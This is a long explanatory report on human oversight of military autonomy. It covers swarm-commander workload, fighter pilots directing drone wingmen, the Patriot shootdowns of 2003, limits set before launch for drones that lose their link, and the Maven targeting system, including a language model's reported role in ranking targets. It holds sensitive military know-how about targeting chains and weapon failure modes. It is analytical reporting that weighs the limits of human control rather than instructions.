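A person can direct far more machines by giving orders to groups. DARPA tried this in its OFFSET programme, which aimed for swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of two people who commanded such a swarm in November 2021, mostly at a mock town on an army base in Kentucky.

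The two usually took turns. The commander saw a model of the town through a virtual-reality headset and chose "tactics", such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software picked robots that were close enough and had suitable cameras, and the robots worked out their own routes. On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander launched a prepared plan of eight tactics, and 74 real vehicles set off in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The commander therefore began with eight tasks to supervise, which is much closer than 74 to the numbers in the simulator studies.

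Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, showed overload. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", while *GURU* stresses that workload "repeatedly crossed an overload threshold" in the same study. Both descriptions are accurate, but overload was more common in the busiest periods. In those first 35 minutes in front of the visitors, 16 per cent of the estimates showed it.

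The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and happened the next day, when the radio network kept failing and few vehicles were active. One commander also recalled feeling "red lined" when he or she could not trust the software to choose vehicles. During one shift it assigned real and simulated drones interchangeably, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander said "We were flying blind" about another time, when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old.

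In all these cases, the trouble arose because delegation broke down. A commander who can no longer order a group of vehicles to inspect a building has to direct each vehicle separately, so eight tasks can turn into dozens. An enemy could cause the same problem deliberately by jamming the network.

Ordinary soldiers might not do as well. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, and other people changed the batteries and watched for accidents. The workload estimates may also be wrong. Stress seems to have inflated the physical part. The visual part may be too low, because the headset could not be worn with an eye tracker and the estimate came instead from a model of someone supervising a single drone. A hundred vehicles probably give a commander more to look at.

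The study's most important limit is that nobody had to judge whether a blurred shape was a rocket launcher. The robots looked for printed markers, which the software matched to a list of hostile fighters, non-combatants and other objects. The commander also had no useful live video to check; earlier trials had found the images too poor and the network too limited. The study is good evidence that one trained person can send a hundred robots around a town, but almost no evidence that one person can validate the targets they find. Adams called the work a "first step" and not "a final solution" in a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*.

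Swarms also change size as vehicles break down, get shot down or join from elsewhere. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the swarm grew by eight or more between clips, they made more mistakes than when its size stayed the same. When it shrank by only two, accuracy barely changed. Several viewers described relief when the number fell, but the group tended to rate a clip as at least as hard after a larger swarm as after one of the same size. A pilot who loses a wingman may therefore not immediately feel the full benefit of having fewer to watch. The effects were modest, though, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring.

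### Two wingmen in the air, eight in the plans

The flights with fighter pilots used far fewer vehicles. In 2025 the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie jet drones in an air combat exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges), the official account, credits the flight with "reducing pilot workload" but gives no measurements and does not say what the workload was compared with. Supervising two drones could well be less work than steering two by hand, but it is much less likely to be less work than flying without drones.

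The F-16C is the more informative case because its pilot flies alone, while the F-15E carries two people. In Lockheed Martin's L-39 test, the person in the back seat also directed two aircraft, both jets standing in for drones. Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that US Navy pilots have commanded multiple CCAs by tablet in an F-35 simulator.

Proposals for combat go well beyond two. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, said planners were starting with at least two CCAs per fighter, and called the planning figure "somewhat arbitrary", according to Janes' *Aiming high*. He later spoke of three to five, and by September 2024 of "bigger numbers than that", as quoted in TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated*. The Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, had suggested six or seven in 2022.

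The highest figure comes from Lockheed Martin. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs*, a Lockheed manager describes a control station that would let a pilot fly a fighter and work with four to eight CCAs. Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, said in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control up to eight. Both figures come from a company that makes the F-35 and hopes to sell CCAs, and a pilot who can send orders to eight drones may not be able to supervise them in a fight.

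The fan-out formula can estimate how long each wingman must fly acceptably without the pilot's attention if she supervises eight. If she has half her attention to spare, spends 20 seconds on each order and keeps each wingman waiting for 20 seconds, each must manage 200 seconds alone when she supervises three, and 600 seconds (ten minutes) when she supervises eight. A wingman on patrol might manage ten minutes, but one in a missile fight probably would not.

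Air Force officials have drawn different conclusions about whether software can close the gap. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the service's director of force design, said in January 2025 that tests and simulations supported ratios "bigger than we thought". He said fairly simple autonomy had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*. The exact ratio was classified, and he gave no workload figures.

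On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, sounded much less confident. He told a conference that operators in general already face a "massive cognitive load" that is overwhelming them, and warned that with CCAs "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026) adds in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is unclear how many CCAs the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

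Kunkel and Cropsey may both be right, because they were talking about different burdens. Better autonomy lengthens neglect time, so the pilot has to give fewer orders. It does not by itself reduce the data coming back, and every extra wingman brings more sensors. Cropsey wants the pilot's choices about where to point and what to shoot to become "largely intuitive". That would shorten interaction time, but a pilot who decides to shoot intuitively leaves more of the checking to the software that prepared the decision.

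The other way to supervise eight wingmen is to command them in groups. A pilot who sends out two groups of four has only two things to supervise, as long as each group stays together. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found in three experiments that commanding groups is necessary for large teams but makes it harder to see what each machine is doing and to direct it. That loss of visibility and control may be acceptable when the order is to move or search. But if the eight wingmen find eight possible targets, the pilot still has to decide on each one separately.

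## How is a weapon overseen when it acts too fast or out of contact?

People oversee such weapons mostly through decisions they make beforehand. A pilot whose uncrewed wingmen have found eight possible targets can judge each one if she has time and a working link. But an air-defence crew may have only seconds before a missile arrives, and the people who launched a drone may have time but no way to reach it once an enemy jams its radio.

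Armed forces have decades of experience with weapons that leave people little time to decide. The US Army fielded the Patriot air-defence system with an automatic mode in 1984, and investigators later examined two of the system's worst mistakes in detail.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station on the back of a lorry. The control station is the only part with people in it during an air battle, according to the Department of the Army's *Operations and Training, Patriot* (1987). An officer and an enlisted operator sit at the two main screens, and a third soldier handles communications.

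When the radar picks up an object, the computer starts a track, which is a record of where the object is and how it is moving. It classifies the track by comparing the flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The battery also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The computer then labels the track as a friend, unknown or hostile. The crew see these results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

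A missile can't answer an IFF query, so silence counts as a sign that the track is a missile. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is silent too.

Patriot has an automatic mode, in which the battery fires unless somebody stops it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot. The crew sets identification to automatic or manual separately, so a crew that authorises every shot may still be relying on the system's automatic identification of targets.

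John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot at intervals for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of error because they expected to use it only in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and its rules did not work well for ambiguous tracks. The Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for crews to handle each engagement themselves, so they used it. The apparent success led the Army to trust the mode more than Hawley thought it should.

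A crew in automatic mode can take the launchers out of "ready" status so that nothing can fire, halt an engagement before launch, or order the missile to abort after launch. Each of these depends on someone doubting the label in time. Hawley's main criticism is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where operators can influence how the computer conducts an engagement.

### The Tornado

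On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw an icon for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery queried the track and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

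The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which blamed a combination of failures. The criteria Patriot's computer used to identify anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

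The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft that can't identify itself. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

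The battery also had to reach its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have suggested that the track was a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

They had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry. Other accounts give different times:

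- FlightGlobal puts it at under a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor.
- Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds.
- The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three minutes from the wrong classification to the aircraft's destruction.

Some of the gap may come from measuring different intervals, since the three minutes include the missile's flight. FlightGlobal gives the range as 25 km. An interceptor averaging a kilometre per second would cover that in 25 seconds, leaving the crew only that long to change their minds after firing.

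The Tornado would probably have survived if the Patriot crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and was not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

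In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so there was a human in the loop. The crew had the authority to hold fire and a working control, but all their information came from the same faulty classification, and they had no practice at recognising a false alarm.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the launchers could not fire until someone returned them to ready.

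Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his ship in an F/A-18. In Hawley's account, interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the supposed missile and found White's aircraft instead.

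The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different, official account from US Central Command, which found that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

Hawley's version explains how Patriot could show a missile where there was only a slower aircraft, which the official summary did not. But it is one expert's account, published 14 years after the event, although he had led the Army's study of the human errors involved. In his version nobody decided to fire, whereas in Central Command's several people took part in the decision, each relying on the others' agreement. That agreement was weak evidence, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

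An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight because he doubted the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Thousands of friendly flights for each missile

Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

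US Patriot batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That is the relevant figure for a crew looking at an icon labelled "missile". Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 sorties, but, as with the wrongly flagged lorries, a low error rate did harm because real targets were so rare.

The Board found that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that gave the same warning about IFF in exercises in the region. If friendly aircraft often fail to reply to IFF signals, a missing reply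 is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

People also make this kind of mistake when weapons don't fire automatically. In the same war, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, first withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, so each shot needed the Air Force's specific permission. A ballistic missile can arrive before permission is given, and Hawley writes that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

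The U.S. Army's 2003 briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding batteries that work alone. By December 2004 the Army had reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. It later decided that two people in a van were no longer enough, and tested a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, where a larger team has a wider view of the airspace. Trainees now practise on cases like the 2003 shootdowns and learn how to question a classification.

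When the Army tested the new software and the coordination centre in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, in conditions like those of 2003. Hawley found in 2017 that training had not become substantially longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

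Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, and automation bias, which had featured heavily in the analysis of the shootdowns, ranked seventh. The new training may have reduced automation bias, or crews may not notice it in themselves. Technical specialists were more worried about it than the others were, which gives the second explanation some support, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

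Warship crews face the same problem. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the 2024 shootdown to a "myriad of issues, some systemic".

### When the link fails

A Patriot crew can at least reach its weapon, but a drone crew depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The enemy can also jam the satellite signals that the drone usually needs to determine its position.

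Designers and commanders therefore have to decide before takeoff what the drone will do if it loses contact. A surveillance drone can circle until contact returns, then fly home. A one-way attack drone isn't built to return, so it can be set to come down somewhere harmless, continue to fixed coordinates or attack something its own sensors have found.

Coming down harmlessly is the safest choice for civilians, but it lets anyone with a jammer defeat the drone, so armies have a strong military reason to let it continue. Under the US policy that only a human may release a weapon, an uncrewed wingman that loses its link should hold its fire, unless the Air Force decides that an earlier approval still counts.

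Crews can lose a link because of service restrictions as well as jamming. In November 2026, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service from the American company SpaceX, had disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian attack drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. At least some of Ukraine's air defence therefore still depended on a connection that another party could restrict.

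### What drones in Ukraine choose for themselves

Reports from the war use "autonomous" for drones that automate very different decisions. Some only navigate on their own. Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images, according to a Ukrainian adviser cited in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). This makes them harder to stop, but a person still chooses the destination.

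With terminal guidance, the operator finds a vehicle on the video and marks it, and software then keeps it in the centre of the picture and steers the weapon towards it for the last part of the flight. If jamming cuts the link over the last few hundred metres, the attack continues and the operator can no longer call it off. Smoke or a similar vehicle nearby may cause the software to follow the wrong object.

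No person picks the specific object attacked by a drone that selects its own target, as with Israel's Harpy. In December 2026 Kryzhanivska reported that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv on 2 December. Guidance can mean navigation alone, so the strike is not evidence that software chose what to hit. Analysts she cites believe Russia is using daytime raids by jet-powered drones to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

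Other reports are less clear about what the AI does. Kryzhanivska wrote in October that Ukraine describes a new Russian drone, Koshchei, as having AI capabilities, but the AI might only avoid obstacles. *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes AI that helps drones recognise targets under jamming. That could mean highlighting a vehicle for an operator or choosing one without an operator.

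There is therefore good evidence that drones navigate for themselves, and there are credible reports that some can also select targets. How often they do so in combat is unclear. Investigators can find a camera and a processor in the wreckage, but they have much more difficulty establishing what the software did in the last minute of flight. This is consistent with Al-Monitor's August report that experts knew of no confirmed case against people.

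### Limits set before launch

When nobody can communicate with a weapon, people can control it only through conditions set in advance. The main conditions restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Patriot had rough equivalents of all four, although its crews could still intervene.

| Limit | Example for a drone hunting rocket launchers | Rough equivalent for Patriot | How it can fail |
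|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only objects that the software labels "rocket launcher" | Criteria for an anti-radiation missile | The criteria also fit something harmless, such as a Tornado |
| Area | Four kilometres of road | Safe corridors for returning aircraft | Civilians enter the area, or a friendly aircraft leaves its corridor |
| Duration | 30 minutes | Time the launchers spend at ready | The scene changes before the time runs out |
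| Number of attacks | One | None while the launchers are on standby | Somebody lifts the limit by mistake, as may have happened with the F/A-18 |

These limits can reduce risk even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose the drone's software wrongly flags one lorry in 20, and four lorries an hour use the road. In a 30-minute search the drone meets two lorries, and the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. In a five-hour search it meets 20, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the drone is also limited to one attack, it can attack only once even if the software wrongly flags several lorries.

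The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but if a convoy of lorries carrying pipes comes past, the software may well flag all of them. So the commander who sets the limits needs to know what normally uses the road and what kinds of object the software misidentifies.

### A bus stops beside the launcher

Suppose an officer watches live video of a rocket launcher parked beside an empty road. She sends a drone that can select its own target, and sets the limits listed in the table. Five minutes into the ten-minute flight, a jammer cuts the link to the drone. Three minutes later, a bus breaks down next to the launcher and the passengers get out.

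The drone arrives and attacks, killing the passengers. The software has followed its instructions correctly, because the launcher is the right type of target on the right stretch of road, the 30 minutes have not run out, and this is the first attack.

A drone flying to fixed coordinates would have done the same, and struck that spot even if the launcher had driven away and left only the bus. A drone with terminal guidance alone would not have attacked, because the link failed before its operator was close enough to mark the launcher. If the link had held until the last few seconds, the operator would probably have seen the bus.

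These weapons differ in how much time passes between a human's last look at the target and the strike. The officer could have kept that time short by ordering the drone to abandon the attack if it lost contact for more than a minute. That would have saved the passengers, but the jammer would then have protected the launcher every time. She could also have forbidden attacks when a bus was nearby, but this would have worked only if she had thought of it and the software could recognise a bus from above.

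### Whether such limits amount to control

One argument for setting limits in advance is that it gives people more time to think. A person who sets them hours ahead can study the map, ask who uses the road and look up how often the software is wrong, which a crew with a minute to decide cannot do. The British inquiry gives this argument some support, since tighter criteria in Patriot's computer might have saved the Tornado even if nobody in the battery had acted differently. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. In that situation, limits set earlier may be the only effective control left.

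The objection is that nobody judges the actual target. The officer decided that rocket launchers on that road were fair targets, but she never decided to hit this launcher with these passengers beside it. A person looking at the scene can respond to things nobody thought to list, such as a broken-down bus or a crew waving a white flag. The Tornado case also supports this objection, because the evidence that would have cleared the aircraft was about to appear on the screen, after any limits set in advance had already been applied.

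Defenders can reply that gunners have long shelled places they could not see. But gunners know that a shell will hit whatever is there, so they have to consider everything in the area. A commander with a selective weapon may accept a larger or busier area, assuming that the weapon will strike only its intended targets, and so rely on the software's ability to recognise targets instead of checking what else is there.

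A good test of practical control is whether the commander would still launch if she expected the software to choose the wrong object in the area. She reasonably might if the area were a desert with only enemy radars in it, but not if it included a road that buses use. Her control over an attack near the road is therefore only as good as her knowledge of the software's errors and of who will be on the road when the drone arrives. This test does not settle whether the law requires a human judgement about each attack.

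## What does decision-support software do between the sensor and the strike?

Decision-support software turns sensor data into a possible target and proposes ways to strike it. The people who approve targets can then judge each one shortly before the strike, which the officer whose drone hit the launcher and the bus passengers could not do.

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. Most people call it Maven, which is also the name of the wider Pentagon programme that supplies some of its image-recognition models.

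### One vehicle, from image to damage report

Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle in a walled compound. The Maven software puts the picture on one map with drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the programme, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

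People cannot look at every satellite image. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. A computer-vision model therefore does the first search. It has learned from labelled pictures what launchers, radars and guns look like, and it draws a yellow box around a vehicle and labels it "missile launcher". The label describes only what the vehicle looks like, and a change in conditions can make it less reliable. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who noticed the models getting worse when the weather shifted and had the developers improve them.

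An analyst accepts or rejects the label. The staff need records to learn what the compound is. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that Maven cross-references sources such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases. Suppose the record lists the compound as a missile depot, so the label now looks more convincing. Intelligence staff also keep no-strike lists of places such as schools, and the compound is not on any of them.

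Next the staff decide whether the vehicle is worth attacking. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer's account from about 2023, describes how an Army corps that helped develop Maven did this. Staff checked each detection against documents the commander had approved, which set out the most valuable kinds of target, how to attack each kind, and the standards a detection had to meet. Detections that passed went to Maven's Target Workbench, which ranked them by priority.

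Maven then ranks the aircraft or launchers that could carry out the strike by factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this sequence publicly in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes him describing how to turn an object on the map into a detection: "left click, right click, left click". A user picks one of the proposed courses of action, someone with the authority approves it, and the order goes to the firing unit. Drones or satellites then look at the compound again so analysts can judge the damage.

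| Step | What software computes | What it looks up | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A box and a label | Nothing; the model relies on its training | Whether to accept the label |
| Identify | Matches between the detection and stored records | Target databases and no-strike lists | Whether the object is what the label and records suggest |
| Prioritise | An order of importance | The commander's priorities | Whether to pursue it |
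| Choose a weapon | A ranking of aircraft and launchers | Their positions, fuel and munitions | Which option to use |
| Approve | Nothing essential; it forwards the request | The evidence attached to the request | **Whether to strike** |
| Assess | A summary of the damage reports | Earlier images and reports | Whether the strike worked, and whether to repeat it |

The last column may overstate the human role in practice. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, counted six points in Maven's targeting cycle where people used to make decisions. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that computers were replacing people at three of them and that people were becoming supervisors at a fourth. People still decided at the other two, one of which was the commander's final decision to strike. Her count dates from 2023 and 2024, and the software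 has done more since.

Accepting a label can also take very little thought. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that one officer described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Targets prepared in advance and targets found in the fight

US forces call a target "deliberate" if they prepared it in advance, sometimes years before a war, and "dynamic" if they found or chose it during the fighting. The compound, which has long been in a database, would be a deliberate target. The vehicle would be a dynamic one, because nobody knew it was there until the satellite passed over.

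For deliberate targets, a commander asks for options and intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets. A specialist called a weaponeer matches them to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Computer vision adds little here, because a target such as a depot has not moved. The software mostly searches and ranks records, proposes weapons and helps fit hundreds of strikes into one plan.

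Dynamic targets depend much more on computer vision. A launcher may drive away within the hour, so the software helps by spotting it quickly and finding an aircraft close enough to strike it. The staff may have no file on the launcher, only a label and a few minutes of video.

The likely errors therefore differ between the two kinds of target. With a dynamic target, the main danger is a wrong label, as with the lorry carrying pipes. A deliberate target may no longer be a military site, even if it is where the record puts it and looks as it did in the old photographs. Staff usually have more time to discover this, but they have to check the target again to do so.

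### What Claude has been reported to do

Maven also contains large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Until 2026 the model in Maven was Claude, made by Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks.

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that language models sped up the steps leading to a decision during the Iran war but did not find targets in images. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe tools for analysing uploaded files and for building assistants that draw on an organisation's own information. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of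 action.

Reports differ on whether Claude recommended targets. Defense One, citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude did not recommend them directly and describes it as a sophisticated interface that helped Maven's other parts work together. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list, for example, radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by strategic importance. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also says Claude helped planners decide on targets and priorities. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly also used AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal, but does not attribute that work to Claude.

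These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an officer asks for all missile depots within 50 kilometres, most important first, a language model can assemble the list from existing records without finding any new targets. But the officer will probably start at the top, so for the purposes of oversight the list is a recommendation, like the ranked lists in Rovira's experiment, whatever the software's makers call it.

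Officials have mainly denied that AI makes the final decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes an 11 March post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war. Neither statement establishes how far software had narrowed the choice beforehand. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon was later preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October 2026, amid a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

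### How one old record spreads

Now suppose the army closed the depot eight years ago and sold it to a company that drills wells, but nobody updated the database. The vehicle is a drilling rig with a long mast that folds flat on the back of a lorry.

The analyst doubts the label but accepts it because the vehicle is standing in a missile depot. The software gives the target a high priority because depots and launchers matter to the commander, and it proposes a heavy weapon because destroying stored missiles requires one. The lawyer weighs the expected military gain against the harm to civilians, and expects few civilians inside a depot. The site isn't on the no-strike list, because nobody adds a site they believe is military. If someone asks a language model to summarise the case, it will probably produce a clear paragraph about a launcher at a depot.

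After the strike, images show a collapsed roof and a burnt vehicle. The analysts report that the strike destroyed the target, which is true of the building and the vehicle, but they may still miss the mistake at this last check.

Everyone in this chain could have done their job properly. The approving officer sees what look like four separate reasons to strike: a label, a priority, a legal opinion and a no-strike search that found nothing. At least three rest on the same old record, and the analyst accepted the label because of it. The same problem arose when Patriot batteries reinforced each other's mistake about an F/A-18.

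Faster software reduces the number of times a person handles a target's record and might wonder how old it is. The software does not create the outdated records, and a clerk with a card index could pass one along too. If one record in 1,000 were outdated, a campaign against 13,000 recorded targets would include 13 such mistakes. Defense One argues that targeting at Central Command had become too fast for the staff to check the data, citing the strike on a school in Minab, in a building that had once belonged to an Iranian base.

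Maven could also make old records easier to spot. Manson notes that the system tags every piece of data so that people can trace the basis for a decision. Investigators can use those tags after a strike, but to help the drilling company, someone would have had to check the record's age beforehand and compare the record with recent pictures of who went in and out.

### From drone video to 100,000 users

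The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video, because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. The first models were deployed in Somalia that year and worked badly. They processed each frame separately, so the boxes marking detected objects flickered on and off, and operators soon disconnected the models. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of the detections were still wrong, according to Kraus.

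Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after its employees protested. Palantir then built the map display that became the Maven Smart System. The XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020, and in 2022 used it to pass the locations of possible Russian targets to Ukraine. The Americans called these "points of interest" to avoid implying that they had joined the war.

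On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. The deadline is the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Palantir says the part of Maven run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had held this status since 2023.

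By then every US combatant command used the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Many of them may never work on targeting. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Training has lagged behind this growth. Instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.

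NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in the spring of 2025. That version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, with approval for use on classified networks, according to Rozouvan in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

### What the speed figures count

People often quote Maven's figures together, although they measure different things. One comes from Manson, who says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026).

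| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 267 in one day | Kraus | Points of interest passed to Ukraine, on the busiest day |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | CSIS | Targets struck with Maven's help on the first day of the Iran war |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Klare, from the White House | Targets struck in Iran |
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | GZERO Media, from Manson | Targets the system can process |
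| 1,000 an hour | Probasco | A goal for decisions, including decisions to dismiss a target |
| About 20 people instead of 2,000 | Probasco | Staff in a targeting cell, comparing exercises with the 2003 Iraq war |

The strikes in Iran averaged about 340 a day, far below 5,000, so processing a target does not mean hitting it. The 5,000 figure may not be independent evidence, because an anonymous official in Manson's book credits language models with a fivefold increase in speed, which is the same ratio.

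The 13,000 strikes also do not show how many targets AI found. The White House listed more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones, without separating deliberate targets from dynamic ones. Manson herself says the pace of the first day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

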